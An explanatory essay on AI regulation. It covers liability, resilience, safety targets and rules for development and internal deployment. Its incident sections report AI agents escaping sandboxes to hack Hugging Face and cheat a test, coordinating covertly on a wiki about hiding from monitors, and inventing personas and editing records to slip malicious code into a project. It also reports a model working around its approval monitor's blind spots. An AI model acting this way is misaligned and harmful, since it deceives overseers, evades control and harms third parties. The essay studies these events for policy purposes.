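Loss of control is harder to define safely, because a model that refuses an order looks disobedient. The law could count a model as out of control only if it resists people by deceiving them, sabotaging their work or trying to prevent a shutdown. A model that openly declines a task is still under their control if it leaves them free to retrain it or shut it down. A regulator limited to that definition could not ban a model for declining to spy on citizens. A refusal in the middle of a battle might still get people killed, as Katsas feared, but the military can deal with that by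 testing models in advance and buying a different one if one refuses.

Narrow wording is not enough, however. The 2010 law's definition was already fairly narrow, covering adversaries who sabotage military systems, yet Hegseth applied it to an American company after a contract dispute.

A duty to give written reasons makes this kind of stretching easier to expose. The 2010 law required Hegseth to find that no milder measure would work, and Lin noticed that the government's records didn't show what alternatives he had considered. But the motive was unusually easy for her to identify, because Trump and Hegseth had announced it on social media, where Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". More discreet officials would have written something neutral. A law could make such a motive harder to hide by requiring a regulator to publish its evidence, apart from details that would help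 attackers, and to treat models with the same abilities alike.

Independent testers could settle some disputes before they reached a judge. The claim that Anthropic could secretly switch off Claude was a technical one, and cloud companies and the Pentagon already tested each new version before using it. A neutral body could have settled the claim in March by publishing its findings. Such a body would need to be independent of ministers as well as companies. CAISI, which tests frontier models for the government, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June export order. Even a fully independent tester could establish only what a model is able to do, and somebody else would have to decide how much risk the public should accept.

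Courts are the usual protection against an official who ignores the evidence, but they were slow and inconsistent in this dispute. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars, and the appeals court then reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motives. Judges are also reluctant to overrule the executive on national security, especially in wartime. To handle emergencies, a law could let a regulator block a release at once, but the order would lapse after perhaps two weeks unless a judge extended it. The law could also require judges to examine the technical evidence themselves instead of presuming that the government is right. Under such a law, a dangerous model would sometimes be released because the regulator could not prove its case in time.

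None of these limits would stop a government from misusing AI that it had bought lawfully. Patel therefore wants laws that restrict the government itself, including a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and censorship. The Pentagon told Anthropic that mass surveillance is already illegal, but Patel points out that some forms of it are legal. The Fourth Amendment does not protect data that Americans have shared with a bank, phone company or email provider. The government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant, though until now it has lacked the staff to read it all.

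Patel estimates what it would cost to remove that obstacle for the country's 100 million security cameras. If a model examined one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame, it would process about 315,000 trillion tokens a year. At ten cents per million tokens, that would cost roughly $30 billion. Patel assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, so the same work would cost $300 million two years later. Prices may fall more slowly than that, but the American government could afford even the first figure.

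A law against such surveillance would bind every agency whichever model it used, unlike a clause in one company's contract. It would also address Thompson's main complaint about Anthropic's limits, that nobody had elected Amodei to set them. Members of Congress are elected, and they can restrict the military's use of AI without giving any company a veto over it.

A ban on surveillance would be hard to enforce. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, and the phone records programme ran for years with a secret court's approval. A ban would require inspectors who could see the agencies' records of how they use AI and report to Congress without permission from the officials they were investigating.

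## Is it enough to ban harmful uses of AI?

Dwarkesh Patel would ban destructive uses of AI but not regulate the models themselves. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described these uses as acts that would also be unacceptable if a human did them.

Patel's comparison with industrialisation supports more than a ban on harmful uses. Governments also forbid people to make or keep chemical weapons, so they can step in before anyone releases the gas. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the models themselves, which Patel wants to avoid.

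Much of what he proposes is already law. Hacking and murder are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, so legislators need a new ban only for harms that older laws missed. One such ban is the Take It Down Act, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the main federal law on AI so far. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report.

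The great advantage of laws against harmful uses is that they are hard for officials to abuse. A prosecutor has to prove a harmful act in court, and cannot keep a model off the market because the president dislikes the opinions in its output. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also prefer to put the burden on the people who do the harm, and they give a precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

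### Whom does punishment deter?

Criminal law prevents harm mainly by making people afraid of the penalty. Someone who considers a crime rationally will compare the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the police catch one hacker in ten, a fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000, which will not deter a theft worth $200,000. A government can raise the fine or catch more hackers, but it still has to identify and catch them, and they must have something to lose.

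Most people who might misuse AI meet those conditions. A business that uses a model to cheat its customers has an address, a bank account and managers who don't want to go to prison. End-use bans therefore suit fraud, harassment and careless use by companies. Each case also does limited damage, so legislators can learn from early cases and improve the law.

Foreign hackers are harder to deter. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, recalls that state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025 to try to break into American government systems. An American indictment means little to a hacker whose government employs him. Identifying an attacker can also take years. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI did not settle on its final suspect, a scientist at an army laboratory, until about 2008, and he killed himself before prosecutors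 could charge him. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat the ability to trace a biological attack as a deterrent in its own right.

Some attackers accept death or capture. The September 11 hijackers meant to die, so the threat of prison could not have deterred them. Eric, the imaginary teenager in Smith's Noahpinion essay, acts in a rage, wants to burn civilisation down and is unlikely to be thinking about prison. People like this are rare, and the law can usually treat them as exceptions. But one of them with a pathogen could kill more people than all ordinary murderers combined. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, government testing institutes now regard a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

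Penalties don't work on an AI system that acts against its instructions, because it has no money to pay a fine and a prison sentence would not affect it. There may be no human culprit either. In July 2026 the public learned that, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hacking laws mostly cover intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one.

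*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post from that month, proposes to close this gap by treating the agent's intent as the company's. If a person would be guilty of hacking for doing what the agent did, the company would be guilty too. Prosecutors could then punish the company, but this would work only if the threat of punishment made the company more careful beforehand.

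### Making the developer pay

Unlike an end-use ban, civil liability gives developers a reason to be careful, because victims can sue them. In the United States, victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts often apply the Learned Hand formula, which JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, gives as:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If a $1 million filter would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $5 million, so a company that leaves out the filter is negligent.

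The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts apply this test too narrowly for AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares a developer with a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip at all. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would be unlikely to lose in court, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

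Weil therefore wants strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Porcaro also favours strict liability for AI. But the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI developers if they see AI as socially useful, so legislators would probably have to. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies to test their systems better, as it has in computer security.

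If the law treated AI like a gun, it could protect developers from liability when people misuse their systems. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which shields gun makers from liability for crimes that people commit with their products. Weil attributes this mainly to politics, but he also argues that AI developers can try to build safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder.

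### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Even strict liability deters a company less when the damage would be more than it can pay. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, about two-thirds of what the American economy produces in a year. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's expected loss from liability is at most $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

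expected damage = 1% × $20 trillion = $200 billion

most the company can expect to pay = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The other $190 billion of risk falls on the public. If the company could remove the danger by delaying the model for a year, at a cost of $30 billion, the delay would be well worth it for society, and refusing would be negligent under the Learned Hand formula. But the company's owners would be spending $30 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, so they would do better to release the model. The same would be true if the possible damage were $40 trillion, because they cannot lose more than the company. For a start-up worth $10 billion with the same model, the owners' expected loss would be only $100 million.

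This is a serious weakness because, according to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

Compulsory insurance could help, much as it does with cars. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that insurers charge riskier customers more, so a developer would save money by being safer. If the trillion-dollar company had to buy an extra $3 trillion of cover, a premium that matched the risk would be $30 billion. The danger would then cost the company's owners $40 billion in all, and the year's delay would be worth paying for.

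No insurer could offer anything like that much cover, though, and Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers pulling back from AI. Insurers would also have trouble setting the premium. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events and no precise model. A rough price would still be better than none, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the federal government, which already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, should have them do the same for severe AI risks.

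*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that the leading developers set up a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, to enforce safety standards and investigate incidents. Its members would understand the technology and have their own money at risk, but they might be lenient with one another, and a large enough catastrophe would ruin them all.

Weil proposes making companies pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that cannot find enough volunteers for a drug trial and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer side effects and sue. The court would award them compensation, then add punitive damages for the much larger disaster a system that deceives people might have caused.

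This only works if near misses are common. To face the full $200 billion, the trillion-dollar company would need a 20% chance of a near miss that cost it everything, or 20 near misses for every catastrophe. American judges might not allow such awards anyway. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and a near miss may have done very little harm to compensate.

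### Defences that work whatever the model

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for relying more on protecting the targets of misuse, because a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email may be for an advertising campaign or for a scam that steals passwords. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers, so the better defences are email filters, secure browsers and trained staff. If they are right, Weil's distinction between AI and guns is weaker than he thinks.

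They call this approach resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. A leak or a cheaper training method could defeat nonproliferation, and they estimate that it delays wider access by a few months at most.

Software repairs are the clearest case for resilience, since fixing a flaw closes it to every attacker, whichever AI model they use. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found flaws faster than any human for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to their own systems. The early internet was much less secure, and 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect more trouble of this kind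 for schools, hospitals and power grids, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* promises money for such organisations.

Limits on models can also hurt defenders. During the July attack, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had required the American companies to restrict their models' cyber abilities as a condition of release.

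The best place to stop a man-made pathogen is probably the order for DNA. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping it. These checks matter because synthesising a pathogen costs under $100,000, according to *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026). But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, and might also order something that is not on any list of known pathogens. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed some of them, and the software's makers had to update it.

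If an attacker releases a pathogen, monitoring can limit the damage. When infections double every three days, health officials who notice an outbreak ten days sooner will find about a tenth as many people infected. Hospitals would be slow to notice the virus in Smith's story because it spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill, so officials would have to look for it in sewage or in samples from healthy people.

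Unlike punishment, good defences can discourage people who are willing to die, because even they want their attack to succeed. But the defences have to keep up with the number of attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that whatever works against existing bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorism with AI. That is true of each attempt, but if there are more attempts, more will succeed. If defences stop 95% of attempts, two attempts will probably both fail, but about ten out of 200 will succeed. Scharfman and Strahle fear that AI will help attackers faster than anyone can build physical defences. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, thinks there is still time to build them, although scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses.

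Governments have been slow to fund resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan say this is partly because many legislators, agencies and local bodies have to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were still calling resilience "the most neglected component" of the response to AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

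### When the danger starts inside the company

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought resilience would also protect people from AI systems that disobeyed. They expected companies to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that ignored its users' wishes would fail early and do little harm. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised part of this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and to meet standards for how they organise their safety work. These are rules for developers, so even the leading advocates of resilience no longer think that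 regulating how people use AI is enough.

They still believe that companies can contain disobedient agents with the right security. They are encouraged that the agents behind the 2026 incidents covered their tracks badly, and that people discovered them before they did serious harm. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that such controls would be enough if the AI did not share its developers' aims.

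Weil's punitive damages also depend on whether small failures reveal which systems are dangerous. If they keep doing so, courts will have plenty of near misses to penalise. But a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, in which case neither the courts nor the company would get a warning.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says his framework is correct unless there is a break with the past, for example because AI systems start to design better AI systems. Anyone who expects such a break soon has reason to want rules that apply while a developer is still building and testing a model.

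## What would rules have to achieve to prevent a catastrophe?

Several things have to go wrong before AI causes a catastrophe. First, a developer trains a model capable of mass harm. Nobody notices the danger, or someone does and the work continues anyway. Then a person who wants to misuse the model gets it through a release or a theft, or the model itself acts against its developer's wishes. Finally, the victims' defences fail.

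Resilience strengthens those defences. Rules for developers can break the chain earlier, but only under six conditions:

- The rules cover every developer able to build a dangerous system.
- They reveal the danger in time.
- They give somebody the power to stop the work.
- Developers comply.
- Nobody can steal the model weights.
- Officials can change the rules as fast as the technology changes.

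Rules would have to cover every developer capable of causing a catastrophe, because a single one left out could cause it however careful the others were. A law that covers only large companies, or only models above a compute threshold, could miss a small team that retrains an open-weight model to make it dangerous. Governments would also have to apply the rules to their own laboratories, since an army can lose control of a model just as a company can.

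Discovering a danger helps only if enough time remains to deal with it:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

IAEA inspectors usually have weeks or months, but with stolen weights or an AI agent loose on the internet, officials might have hours.

Transparency rules can reveal a danger without preventing it, because they give officials no power to stop the work. Even an order to stop is useless if the developer ignores it. A company may prefer a fine to losing a race worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and officials cannot punish a training run they never hear about. Voluntary promises are even weaker. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, but dropped this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

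Theft would defeat all of these measures, because the thief would have the model without the developer's safeguards or legal duties. Amodei therefore wants the law to require strong security for model weights, and companies to test that security by having experts try to break in.

Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He worries that governments are already at least a year behind AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that AI progress has recently sped up. Congress could help by setting the goals in law and letting an agency update the tests, but that would give officials more of the discretion that Patel fears.

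### How reliable would the rules have to be?

Rules can work fairly well at every step and still fail often. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that success at one step, or with one model, does not affect the chances at another. Suppose the rules cover 90% of the dangerous models that developers build, testers recognise the danger in 80% of those, and regulators stop 90% of the models that testers identify.

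share of dangerous models stopped = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

The rules therefore stop about 65% of dangerous models. If developers build ten such models, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.648¹⁰, or about 1%.

The rules would have to stop about 99% of dangerous models to keep the chance that at least one of ten gets through down to 10%. Perfecting one step would not be enough. If testers caught every danger, the share of dangerous models stopped would rise from 65% to 81%, but there would still be an 88% chance that at least one of the ten got through. Each of the three steps would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time to stop 99% overall.

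A dangerous model that gets past the rules may not cause a catastrophe, because people may not misuse it or defences may prevent the harm. Suppose one in ten of the models that got through led to a disaster. Ten dangerous models would create a 30% chance of at least one disaster under the original rules, and about a 1% chance under rules that stopped 99% of them. Good defences make imperfect rules much safer, but they do not make up for rules that miss a third of dangerous models.

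The example unrealistically assumes that failures are independent. If all the testers share a blind spot, their failures will occur together. The chance of at least one failure is then lower than in the example, but several dangerous models may get through at once. The developers most likely to evade the rules may also be the most careless, in which case the models that get through will be more dangerous than average.

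### Safety targets for aircraft and reactors

Aviation and nuclear power both have numerical safety targets. Under American and European guidance for large airliners, each type of catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from experience. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident caused by system faults per ten million hours. They divided this allowance among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures.

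The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages the reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Its benchmark for a large, early release of radioactivity is one per 100,000 years, because a containment building should hold even if the core melts, as the one at Three Mile Island did in 1979. If the world's 440 or so reactors only just met the benchmark for core damage, there would be one such accident about every 23 years. The actual record is somewhat worse, with three major accidents of this kind since 1979.

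By these standards, the target in the invented example is lax, because it lets through one dangerous model in a hundred. A government could set a much stricter target, but it would struggle to show that any developer had met it. Engineers can use long records of use to estimate how often a valve or sensor fails, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. A new model may also fail in a way nobody has thought to test.

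Both industries also learned from their accidents. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the same flight-control software had contributed to both crashes. Regulators were able to ground every aircraft of the type, and did so for well over a year while Boeing changed the software. The crashes were terrible, but people could still act on what they learned from them.

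Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can withdraw it from use. If an engineered pathogen killed much of humanity, or people permanently lost control of AI, better rules afterwards would be little use. Rules to prevent such disasters have to work the first time, so regulators must learn what they can from smaller failures, several of which happened in 2026.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

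In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, but they got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to cheat on the test. The break-in did not improve their scores. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The company had missed earlier signs, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent gain forbidden internet access and exchange messages with other agents. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The leaders who handled the crash did not realize how much the agents were communicating, so they had the service repaired, and testing resumed.

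The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11 and spent the next few days extending their access. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained full control of a group of research computers. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

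The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) later said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The company found no effect on its own customers' data.

Thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work alone.

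Earlier in the year, another group of OpenAI's agents used a little-read German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, exchanging advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others how to carry on. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective reconstructed this from the public record.

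OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to keep quiet. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether there were similar cases, and one of them said it had refused to answer. OpenAI said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

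Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported more than ten additional websites where the agents had communicated without permission, though it said this did not amount to hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers searching the web for traces were still finding more sites.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also visited US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and accessed Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered SEC accounts or changed anything there. Transluce, an independent research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no damage, according to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI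 says its models engaged with US government websites*.

Transluce also found suspicious activity on the websites of the Justice and Commerce departments and several states, but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI. OpenAI did not know about the incidents on federal sites when they happened, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that disclosure had been slower than he would have liked.

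### The UK institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and one was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

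Most of the misconduct came from one Mythos 5 agent. It tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

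The misconduct began on July 25. The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and stopped all the tests within an hour. By then the agent had been contacting strangers for up to three days.

Errors in the instructions explain some of this misbehavior, because they led some agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge by permitted means. But others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. The institute also could not be sure when the agents knew they were dealing with real people and when they thought the exercise was fictional.

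An AI agent may attack a system even after recognising that it is real. According to OpenAI, one of its agents paused during the attack on Hugging Face after it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. It continued when another agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will avoid an act just because it can explain why the act is wrong.

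The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Following what AI can do is the institute's whole job, so a legislature would find it harder to keep its rules up to date.

Tests can also create the danger they are meant to find. In another outside evaluation, by the security company Irregular, OpenAI models reached the public internet even though the testers had intended to isolate them. The mandatory tests Amodei proposes would give more organisations access to powerful models, sometimes with weakened safeguards. A law requiring such tests would also have to set security standards for the testers.

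### Were these incidents serious?

The known harm was small. Most of the activity OpenAI has reviewed was agents looking up public information. Altman says the Hugging Face attack is still the worst case the company has seen, and Hugging Face stopped it without OpenAI's help. Some agents refused to join in.

The incidents also led to improvements. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same kind of test when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. It also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. One could therefore see 2026 as a year in which people learned from accidents successfully, since they found the failures while they were small and corrected them.

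This is a fair argument, and known precautions could have prevented much of the trouble. But we can't know how many incidents went unnoticed, and outsiders discovered several of the known ones. The damage was also limited partly because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. A system trying to avoid being shut down might have done much more harm with the same access. AISI says that in several of the UK cases, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human.

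The aviation industry learns from accidents because independent investigators can demand the evidence. OpenAI, by contrast, chose its outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, and set the terms of their work. They had six days on its premises, and their review covered roughly the week of the break-in but not the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted by Nolan, compared this to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, pointed out that such groups depend on the companies' goodwill for future access.

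American law did not require OpenAI to disclose these incidents. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest models 15 days to report serious incidents and two days to report the most serious ones. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when.

Learning from small failures also works only if the next failure is small too. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That is speculative but plausible, because a more capable agent would be better at hiding.

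### Rules for work inside the company

Checking models before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model that led it. To prevent loss of control, rules have to apply as soon as a model can cause harm, which may be during training.

OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during training or testing. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, they should pause the work. In July, eight days passed between the first intrusion at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI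 to investigate.

This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A company that does it while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage, which is a good reason to make it compulsory. Inspectors would also need access to the monitoring records, since the Hugging Face case shows that a company may fail to act on its own warnings.

Internal deployment needs rules too. In July, before disclosing the attack, OpenAI described problems with a model that it had trained to work on tasks for long periods. When a small group of employees began using the model, it failed in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model showed that it could learn the blind spots of the system that approved its actions and work around them, and the company withdrew access while it built new tests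 and safeguards. Employees were in effect testing the model by using it. A rule could require developers to give a new model only a few users and little access to important systems at first, and to report failures to the regulator.

The most sensitive internal use is automated AI research. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" and that serious safety questions remained, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A model that helps build its successor could pass on its faults, by accident or on purpose. It might also write part of the software that monitors the successor. People would need to review that work independently, and they would have more to review as models took over more of the research.

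A developer also needs to act before an agent copies itself elsewhere. Dean Ball, quoted in the same article, describes agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. An order to the developer would then achieve little, because the developer would no longer control the computers running the agents.

### Limits on the pace of development

Rules inside companies might still be too slow if AI development speeds up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers reach a new level of ability every year and that safeguards for each level take six months to design and check. The safeguards keep up. If automated research cuts the interval between levels to three months, developers will pass four levels a year while safety teams finish safeguards for only two, and the gap will grow by two levels every year.

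AI might also speed up safety work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that safeguards improve along with abilities. This would help, but people would have to be able to trust those models, and judges and inspectors would probably not speed up as much.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi reprinted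 the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The next month, OpenAI showed that a developer can slow down if it wants to. It paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold until it had better evidence that its safeguards worked. It said that its new security measures had caused great cost and delay. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she says that pacing means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay.

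A law could work the same way, allowing developers to train a more capable model only after they show that they can monitor and contain their current one. A simpler law would limit how much computing power developers could add each year, and some bills already propose limits on pace. The simpler law would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge safeguards, but it would hold back developers whose safeguards were good enough.

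Any limit would delay useful products, including medicines and tools for repairing software. Officials could also use it to hold back a company they disliked, so it would need the same published criteria and quick appeals as a licensing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised another objection in September, when he told reporters that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is an argument against the United States slowing down alone, and it has much less force against a limit that both countries accept and can check.

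The need for a limit also depends on how well the other rules work. If officials could recognise a dangerous model early and stop it within hours, developers could safely move much faster than if every warning took weeks to understand.

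## Can a regulator tell whether a model is dangerous?

Critics of AI regulation doubt that officials can recognise a dangerous model. Their argument goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can collect it. Amodei accepts a version of this argument, writing that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective.

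Hayek's point applies only partly to AI. Knowledge of how people use a model is scattered, so officials who block a model can't know everything that customers lose. But a few companies hold most of the knowledge about what the leading models can do, and a law can require them to disclose it.

Officials may still have to trust the company to explain what it hands over. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's example of a good regulator, let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two of the planes crashed, a House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software from the agency.

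The companies often don't know either. OpenAI's tests missed the faults in its long-running model, and the company found them only when employees began using it. A regulator therefore needs some information that nobody has yet.

### Acting too early or too late

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. By the time a technology's harm is obvious, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

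Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued for waiting in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%, and he considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat. But he worries that early rules tend to last, even when they address the wrong problem. A law against open-weight models, for example, might reduce misuse, but it would also remove a check on AI companies that could become more powerful than governments. Ball said he did not know which effect mattered more, and that nobody else knew enough yet to take big steps.

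He does change his mind when the evidence changes. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. A year later he supported its milder successor, SB 53, partly because he was impressed by new models that reason through a problem before answering.

Amodei's view changed in a similar way. In 2023 and 2024 he expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them, and he feared that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would give later legislators some evidence. By June 2026 he thought that evidence existed, and he asked for binding tests. A government agency could run them, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

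Ball is right that a bad law can be hard to repeal, but waiting can also make a mistake permanent, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. He was also speaking before Claude Mythos Preview and the break-ins of July 2026. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. Legislators could follow this advice by giving an AI law an expiry date, and developers could sell access to a new model for a while before releasing its weights.

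### Choosing which models to test

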